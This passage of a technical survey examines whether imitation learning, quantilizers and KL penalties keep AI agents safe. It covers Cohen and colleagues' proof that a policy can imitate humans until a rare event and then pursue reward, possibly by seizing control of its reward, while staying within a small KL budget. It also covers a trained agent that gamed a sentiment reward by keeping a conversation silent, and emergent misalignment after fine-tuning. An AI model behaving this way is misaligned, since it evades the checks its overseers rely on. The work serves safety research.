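The factor 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of H steps, a whole course of action can become (1/q)^H times as likely. With q = 0.1, four steps can raise the probability of a harmful course of action from 1 in 10,000 to 1.

Even a mild preference can add up this way. Suppose a harm requires 14 particular choices in a row, and half of all people would make each one. Humans cause the harm once in 16,384 runs on average. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks each choice above the alternative causes it every time, even though each choice on its own is common. MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

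A better bound holds if, in every situation the agent can reach, humans would have at most a probability p of committing the harm at each step. The quantilizer's probability of committing it over H steps is then at most Hp/q. For p = one in a million, H = 100 and q = 0.1, that is 0.1%. But demonstrations cannot show how careful people would be in situations they never faced.

Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but this cap applies to unusual good plans as well as unusual bad ones. If a task needs 20 correct choices and half of all people would make each one, about one human plan in a million succeeds. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans would succeed about ten times in a million, while a 0.5-quantilizer applied at each step would always succeed.

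### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often limit the change with a penalty, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Researchers have also used such penalties to keep game-playing systems close to human play. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π‖m),

where m is the imitator and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues give:

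π*(y) = m(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*.

If rewards have a range of R, the best policy makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the imitator does. For R = 1, this cap is about 16 when β is 0.36 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 to a harmful act that the imitator commits once in 10,000 responses, and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy commits that act 69% of the time. If the imitator gives an act a probability of exactly zero, the best policy does too, for any β.

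There is no such cap if rewards are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a measured reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more true utility than it has.

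For example, suppose the imitator's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds about 20 to the average reward, but its KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.00015 nats. The divergence is small because the policy so rarely departs from what the imitator would do.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper bound, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. But they doubt that real errors are independent of utility,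 and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

### Close to the imitator but far from the humans

All these limits measure distance from an imitator, but distance from the humans is what matters for safety. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy close to an imitator that is itself close to the humans may still be far from the humans.

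Suppose the humans never commit a certain act, while the imitator and the final policy each commit it 1% of the time. The KL from humans to imitator, which fine-tuning minimizes, is only 0.01 nats. The final policy's KL from the imitator is zero, but its KL from the humans is infinite. If its KL from the imitator were allowed to reach 1 nat, the final policy could commit the act about 36% of the time.

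Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking policy could exploit such gaps. It concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that gives every program a starting weight as a possible model of the humans, halved for each extra bit of length. Trusted humans act first, then the system does. An event E is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as the clock passing a certain date. When E happens for the first time, some policy can collect nearly the maximum reward from then on while its KL from the imitator is at most Δ bits. Δ is the combined length of programs that describe the reward, the event and a stopping point for the search for a good policy, plus a constant.

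The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that might describe the humans, and add an exception: once E has happened, find a policy with nearly maximal reward and follow it.
2. The exception adds at most Δ bits, so the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
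4. After E, the imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. This limits the KL to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

The exception could be like the employee example, where a policy deletes folders that have no backup. If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the total KL divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however long the policy runs afterwards. Over 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0014 nats per token. Most of the divergence occurs at the switch, because each later action raises the probability the imitator assigns to the model with the exception. An agent can also imitate the humans until a suitable event occurs and save its whole KL budget for that moment.

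More demonstrations of human behavior barely improve the bound. They matter only because the simplest events will already have happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The growth is this slow because a short program can specify a time step trillions of steps away if its number is round, and reaching that step is an unprecedented event.

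Total variation distance would be a worse limit than KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. It increases by the same amount whichever act gains probability, so the best policy moves as much probability as it can to the acts with the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other acts become more likely. A limit of 0.02 would let the policy follow a reward-maximizing plan in 2% of runs, even if no human would ever consider that plan. Any finite limit on KL divergence from a perfect imitator would rule it out.

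### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base model from which the agent's KL divergence was measured. A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total KL divergence could not exceed a set budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

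The agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, which then took few nats to continue. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it could not always keep the student silent.

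When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher as better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the KL budget left empty replies about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. KL per token can therefore be low even when behavior has changed completely.

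A KL divergence of 10 nats would be enough for an agent to adopt a behavior found in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even this share of the training conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from human writers than from the model of them. The experiment covered three agents at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little. It also didn't test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

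### A stricter imitator and the limits of the argument

They propose measuring KL from the help-asking imitator instead. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human demonstrator would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a policy that stays within a KL budget for the first also stays within it for the second. Where the imitator is too uncertain for any policy to fit the budget, the system has to ask for help.

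Even with this remedy, a large KL budget is not a good floor for rare harm. If humans commit some act once in 10,000 tries, a policy that always commits it has a KL of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from them. That fits within the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment. The remedy protects only against acts that humans never or almost never commit, so protecting against other acts requires a tight budget.

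The theorem proves that a low-KL, high-reward policy exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. A real language model is not a Bayesian imitator that considers every program, though Cohen and colleagues expect more careful and open-minded learners to resemble one more closely. The size of Δ also matters. If the extra code took 2,000 bits, the bound would be about 1,400 nats, which would not show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. But an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,400 nats after 140,000 tokens, so the concern is greater for long-running agents.

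The danger also depends on a flaw in the reward that makes nearly maximal reward bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that takes control of its own reward, and they assume that only this can keep reward near its maximum permanently. If the reward measured what people want, an easy way to get high reward would be welcome.

LessWrong commenters on the paper by Cohen and colleagues disagreed about how useful its remedy would be. One objected that it works only until people want a system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results beyond what they can demonstrate. For example, a person can reward a cure for malaria without recognizing the intermediate steps as things they might do. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they aim for performance moderately above the human level rather than the best possible. A third commenter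 compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token.

Similarly, a commenter on another LessWrong post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the KL penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. If so, a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The proofs don't rule this out, because a plan can depart from human behavior at a few decisive tokens while adding little to the total KL divergence.

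### Training without the penalty

Since 2025, several developers have dropped the KL penalty when they train models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, omits it because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from Mistral, also omits the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) does too, because the penalty would discourage the model from learning to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which its base model rarely does.

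*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) bases the choice of whether to use a KL penalty on the source of the reward. A learned reward model is trained on responses from a reference policy, so it makes sense to stay near that policy, but a program that checks answers works equally well on unfamiliar responses. This is a good reason to expect higher accuracy without the penalty, but a weaker argument about safety, because a check of the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the model did something harmful on the way. Without a KL limit, the bounds above no longer restrict how much more often such harm can occur.

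The penalty's effect on performance varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work best for mathematics. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% with a standard training method but lowered it from 54.1% to 53.3% with the paper's own method. *APO* (2025) found that a model for images and text reasoned better without the penalty at most stages of training but did worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it forgot earlier knowledge.

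Part of the disagreement may come from how developers implement the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one way of estimating KL systematically pushes training in the wrong direction. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, versions without this bias always did better.

A small penalty may also make safety tests more informative. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, with and without a weak penalty for moving away from their starting point. With the penalty, accuracy on recorded steps better predicted success in live tasks. The study did not measure harmful acts, but if the same holds for them, tests on recorded situations would better predict the live behavior of agents that stay close to their starting point.

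But strengthening the penalty doesn't always help. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw. *ARMOR* (2026) tested several strengths and found that a very strong penalty discouraged good and bad changes alike. It attributes the weakness of reverse KL partly to its failure to penalize a model for abandoning valid behavior, which may include human precautions.

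## Experiments on imitators that outperform their demonstrators

Zhang and colleagues' proposition is that an exact imitator of a pool of people never outperforms the best of them. Yet some models trained only to imitate, with no reward from the developer, have outperformed all their demonstrators. The proposition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only models that act with exactly the probabilities they have learned, and it assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each prompt.

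### A change of temperature that works like a vote

When a model has learned how often people play each chess move, developers can change how often it plays those moves by setting a temperature τ. The model raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near zero makes the model almost always pick the likeliest move. In an imitator, the likeliest move is the one the demonstrators choose most often, so a low temperature works like a majority vote among them.

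Suppose three players each find the right move in some position with probability 0.6, and each has a different wrong move that they play otherwise. An exact imitator of the group plays the right move 60% of the time and each wrong move 13.3% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 87% of the time, and near zero it is right every time. A single vote among the players, with ties broken by lot, would be right about 74% of the time. The imitator does better at these low temperatures because it has learned the players' probabilities, so its choice is like the result of polling them many times.

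Imitating just one of these players at low temperature would have been enough, because each finds the right move more often than not. Differences between players become essential when each is usually wrong. If each of the three finds the right move only 40% of the time and otherwise makes a different wrong move from the other two, a low-temperature imitator of any one of them is always wrong. An imitator of all three gives the right move a probability of 40% and each wrong move 20%, so at low temperature it always picks the right move.

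Zhang and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. With ten experts, ten equally common areas and ten options per question, each expert is right 19% of the time overall. On every question, the right answer gets 19% of the combined probability and each wrong answer gets 9%, so the vote is again always right.

### Chess models trained on weak players

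Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict written records of games, character by character. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, which is about the average player's rating. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

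At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, well above the rating of any player they had copied. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures. The third model played about as well as the players in its data and did not surpass its cap.

Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

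The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied most in the dataset capped at a rating of 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because there were only three datasets, the measure counts varied good moves as well as varied mistakes, and it leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. None of the models got far beyond 1500, so the cause could also be a limit on how well a network of this size can play from text alone.

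A simpler experiment tests diversity more directly. Five simulated experts each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Maia, an earlier family of networks that imitate Lichess players, had already shown the effect. Zhang and colleagues report that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reaches about 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing it to playing a committee whose members average out their mistakes, though it still makes many human-like blunders. Zhang and colleagues see their own models' improvement as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

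### Voting on words or on whole answers

Sampling from a language model at a low temperature favors the most common next token at each step, which may not lead to the most common answer. Suppose 40% of people answer a question with "Sydney", and 20% each with "New York", "New Delhi" and "New Orleans". "Sydney" is the most common answer, but 60% of answers start with "New". If the model squares the probabilities of the first word, it outputs "Sydney" 31% of the time, compared with 57% if it squares the probabilities of whole answers.

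Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, developed a way to sharpen whole answers. Their program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. Without further training, models with up to 7 billion parameters did nearly as well on competition mathematics as versions trained by reinforcement learning, and better on a programming test.

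Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute the explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that such programs do not reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that keeping only the most probable partial answers reproduces most of the gain. Models they trained to match the sharpened distribution much more closely were more accurate than ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the original model already suited the task. Both papers compare a model with other versions of itself, so neither shows that a model outperforms the people who wrote its training text.

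Talwar and colleagues also connect sharpening with the KL-penalized training described earlier. Raising the probability of whole answers to a power α gives the best policy for the reward β(α − 1) ln m(y), where m(y) is the imitator's probability of answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. Sharpening therefore rewards common answers, whether or not they are good.

### Experts who know different things

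In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform its best demonstrator. They tested all three in a fictional world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, so that no model could have learned the answers in advance. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and tested it by having it complete statements of fact.

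Denoising requires the experts' errors to be independent. When trained on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong at random about the rest, the model got more than 80% right when it gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

The second route, skill selection, requires people to write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of questions about cryptography, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. On an even mix of questions, each is right half the time. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text on cryptography, an exact imitator of their combined text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

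This happens at a temperature of 1. It does not contradict the proposition, because the two experts are not equally likely to answer each question. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, an exact imitator can beat both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be more likely to write about it. If the two experts divided the questions the way they divide their writing, they would also be right 82% of the time, so the imitator does not beat them as a group. Exact matching is still both a floor and a ceiling relative to the group, even when the group does better than any of its members.

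In the experiment on selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the experts had different strengths across 5,000 topics. Accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, and it fell as they wrote more about other things. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to succeed even when non-experts share misconceptions. But they describe corrupting facts at random, as in the denoising test, so the experiment may not have tested shared misconceptions directly.

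The third route, skill generalization, applies to questions no demonstrator can answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer won. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. With all 80,000, the model answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for a method that guesses a common answer of the right type. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because each step is then a fact some expert knows.

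To generalize, a learner needs enough training examples that combine facts. It can memorize every two-step fact separately, or memorize the single facts and learn to join them. Joining becomes simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by some margin, so a learner biased toward simple solutions should then learn to join.

The training data doesn't include the two-step questions, so matching the demonstrators sets neither a ceiling on how well the model answers them nor a floor on how safe its answers are. A model that connects facts that no single person knew together might also connect facts that are dangerous in combination.

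Abreu and colleagues mention a further route, "skill discovery", that their framework leaves out. This presumably means finding something that no combination of the demonstrators' knowledge contains.

### A robot that copies the goal but not the motions

Sometimes demonstrators know what to do but lack the means to do it well. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who controls a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The arm could move along all its axes at once, but behavior cloning copies the person's slow, segmented motion.

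Their method learns how far along the task is and ignores which actions the person took:

1. A network learns to give each demonstrated situation a value that rises toward the goal. With a decay factor of 0.95, a situation 20 steps from the end gets 0.36 and one 10 steps from the end gets 0.60.
2. The robot practices by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each step is the increase in this value. A shortcut from the first situation to the second earns 0.24 at once.
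3. When the robot's own run passes through unfamiliar situations between two that the network can value confidently, the unfamiliar ones get values in between. All other unfamiliar situations count as zero.

Without the third step, the robot would have little reason to leave the demonstrated path. In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could not move diagonally and needed 32 steps. The robot could, and it needed 25.2 on average, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods tested beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the full acceleration, the robot averaged 103 steps against the demonstrator's 264. On a real arm that had to pick up a cube, the method took 12 seconds and behavior cloning took 100. (The version that Li and colleagues published in 2026 gives 11 seconds.)

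This method goes beyond distribution matching because the robot maximizes a reward inferred from the demonstrations. Like the one-sided objectives discussed earlier, it protects only what the reward measures. Joystick control can slow demonstrations, but Li and colleagues note that people may also limit a robot's speed for safety. A measure of progress toward the goal counts both as inefficiency. The experiments measured success and speed but not damage. The method also needs a task with a clear goal state.

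### Errors that a vote makes worse

Voting removes errors that differ from person to person but reinforces errors that most people share. The table compares the three chess players when their errors differ, as before, and when their errors are shared, meaning that every player who misses the right move plays the same wrong one.

| Each player finds the right move | Errors | Imitator right at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | Near τ = 0 |
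|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Different | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| 60% | Shared | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | Different | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| 40% | Shared | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The players in the last two rows are equally skilled, but the vote makes the imitator perfect in one row and always wrong in the other.

A good overall score can hide such failures. Suppose the players are right 70% of the time in four positions out of five, where their errors differ, but only 20% of the time in the fifth, where they tend to fall for the same trap. Each player is then right 60% of the time overall. At a temperature near zero, their imitator is right 80% of the time overall, but it falls for the trap every time, whereas the players fall for it 80% of the time. If the trap causes harm, the imitator is less safe than every demonstrator despite its higher overall score.

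More demonstrators would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for majority votes in which some shared circumstance can push the voters' accuracy below one half. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of that circumstance. Even with a milder correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote shares of a thousand voters are only about as reliable as those of ten independent ones.

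Language models share many errors, which matters when models write the demonstrations. Which errors humans share is a separate empirical question. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pooled 125 answers per question from five models. No method of combining them was consistently more accurate than a single answer. When several models got a competition mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

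A low temperature can provide a better safety floor than exact imitation when only a few people would commit the harm. Suppose 9,999 people in 10,000 would do the same safe thing and one would do something harmful. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator does the harmful thing about once in 100 million times, instead of once in 10,000. But if 60% of employees would delete a folder without checking for a backup, the imitator skips the check 69% of the time at the same temperature, and almost always at temperatures near zero.

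A harm that is rare among people can also become certain when an imitator acts over several steps, as with a quantilizer that chooses again at every step. If the harm requires several choices, and a slight majority of people would make each one, an imitator that always takes the most likely option will make them all and cause the harm every time.

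## Experiments on whether language models copy human flaws

An exact imitator would repeat each human flaw as often as its demonstrators do. In experiments, language models show some human flaws to the same degree as people, some less and some more. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the human error rate on the same task, which many studies did not measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of human text, flaws included. Later training, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, can strengthen or weaken the flaws it has copied.

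### Misconceptions in human text

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the training text. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that predicts human text better should produce more of these falsehoods, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

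This version did best of any model, giving true answers to 58% of the questions with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. The human score was 94%, but it came from one person with internet access, who was probably better informed than the average writer on the web. The researchers also selected 437 of the questions by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The test therefore shows that models repeated misconceptions, but not that they did so more often than people do. Imitation is a more likely cause than the form of the questions, because larger models did better on questions of the same form that involved no misconception.

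This pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best one tested was probably close to human level. Models with only pretraining also seem to improve with size, but they score well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training has probably removed much of the flaw.

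Scores on the new version may partly reflect style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking of 14 models stayed similar after they removed the most revealing pairs of answers.

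Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 popular myths, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality, and compared their error rates with those from an earlier study of psychology students. Two of the models accepted 8% of the myths, and the others 22% and 24%. The human rates were 63% and 51%. The cause of the difference is unclear because all four models had gone through later training, and their training data probably also included text that debunks the myths.

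The models can still endorse the misconceptions, however. When each myth came with a passage arguing for it, written by a language model, acceptance rose to between 41% and 65% in three of the four models. An imitator would behave this way, because text that begins by defending a myth usually goes on to endorse it. A model trained to rely on the documents it receives might do the same.

### Bugs that follow bugs

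Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, learned from public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote more bugs when the code it had to continue contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. This is accurate imitation if careless programmers tend to make several mistakes in the same file. The paper treats this behavior as misalignment because Codex could write better code and did so after good examples. Another possible explanation is that the bugs confused the model by making the prompt unusual, but the paper finds this unlikely because the training data had plenty of poor code.

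*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that a single potential bug in the existing code cut one model's success rate by more than half. This measure counts any failed program, so it doesn't distinguish a model that copies carelessness from one that fails to notice the problem and work around it.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested copying more directly in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They collected 546 bugs from real Java projects, each a faulty line that someone later corrected. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and had them continue it. On average, each model produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was correct 12.27% of the time on these tasks, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Of the models' bugs, 44.44% were identical to the original programmer's, rising to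 82.61% for GPT-4o.

The researchers chose only lines that the original programmers had gotten wrong, so these figures do not show that models write more bugs than people. The identical bugs suggest that pretraining caused the models' errors, either because a model memorized the faulty version or because it learned which mistakes are natural in that place. The researchers compared the text of single lines and did not run the programs. Their data covers ordinary bugs, and models may copy security flaws at a different rate.

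### A strong model with a weak teacher

Sometimes a model learns from flawed examples and ends up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model of humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then let it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
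2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on these labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the gap that the student closes,

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher).

When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, the student typically closed half the gap between the teacher's score and what GPT-4 would score if trained on correct answers. For example, if those two scores were 60% and 90%, the student would score 75%. With an extra term in the loss that rewards confident predictions, the student closed nearly 80% of the gap. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model has to do.

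Voting among demonstrators can't explain the gain, because each student had a single teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that the labels mainly show it which task to perform. The student improves on the labels only where it disagrees with them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat the teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree.

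More thorough imitation can therefore reduce performance. The same paper warns against training the student too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the gain. More demonstrations always helped in the proofs about behavior cloning because the student was judged against the demonstrator. These experiments judge the student against the correct answer, so if it reproduces every label, it is only as good as its teacher.

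According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the teacher's errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one teacher mislabels film reviews at random and another calls every long review positive. A student could easily learn the rule about length, but random errors follow no rule. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin learning when the examples differ from those the teacher was trained on.

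Burns and colleagues give two reasons why future models may copy human flaws more than GPT-4 copied the errors of a small model. Future models will have read a great deal of human text, which may make human errors easier for them to imitate. GPT-4 had also seen human-level answers to similar tasks during pretraining, but a superhuman model will have no examples of superhuman answers in its training text.

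### Narrow bad demonstrations with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

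The demonstrations contained only bad code, so the model did not copy these answers from them. Records of coding tasks do not specify how the assistant should behave in other conversations. The training did not use a reward either. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations caused the change, though the harmful ideas presumably came from pretraining.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its deception rate by 23.1 percentage points and its rate of false answers on TruthfulQA by 19.5 points. Only two of 12 open models became more misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became more misaligned in one of the two runs.

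Other kinds of bad demonstrations affect smaller models too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training data. They scored each behavior by the share of the possible increase that occurred, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average score across datasets and behaviors ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because it also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen's score may be low because the training method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture.

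A common short test can miss misalignment. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to Betley's eight questions, but they scored 0.18 for discrimination on the larger test.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the spread of harmful behavior after fine-tuning is predictable. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from those of the training prompts. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The researchers averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the best layer of each network, so single answers are probably harder to predict. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average without changing the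 content.

Stopping training early may prevent the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. However, each check used 720 responses, so it would probably miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

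### Demonstrators who know more than the model

A flaw can also appear when every demonstration is correct. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model answered factual questions from memory. The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning examples that stated facts the model did not already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose in proportion.

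As in the theory of hidden information, the demonstrators know something that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Fine-tuning the model to imitate them directly causes it to copy their confidence without having their knowledge.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which models responded to unfamiliar questions the way their fine-tuning data had responded to unfamiliar examples. If so, a developer could pair questions the model can't answer with "I don't know" in the fine-tuning data, instead of with the correct fact. Another study it cites found that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so a model might name a newly learned city in reply to an unrelated question.

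### Human and model biases compared

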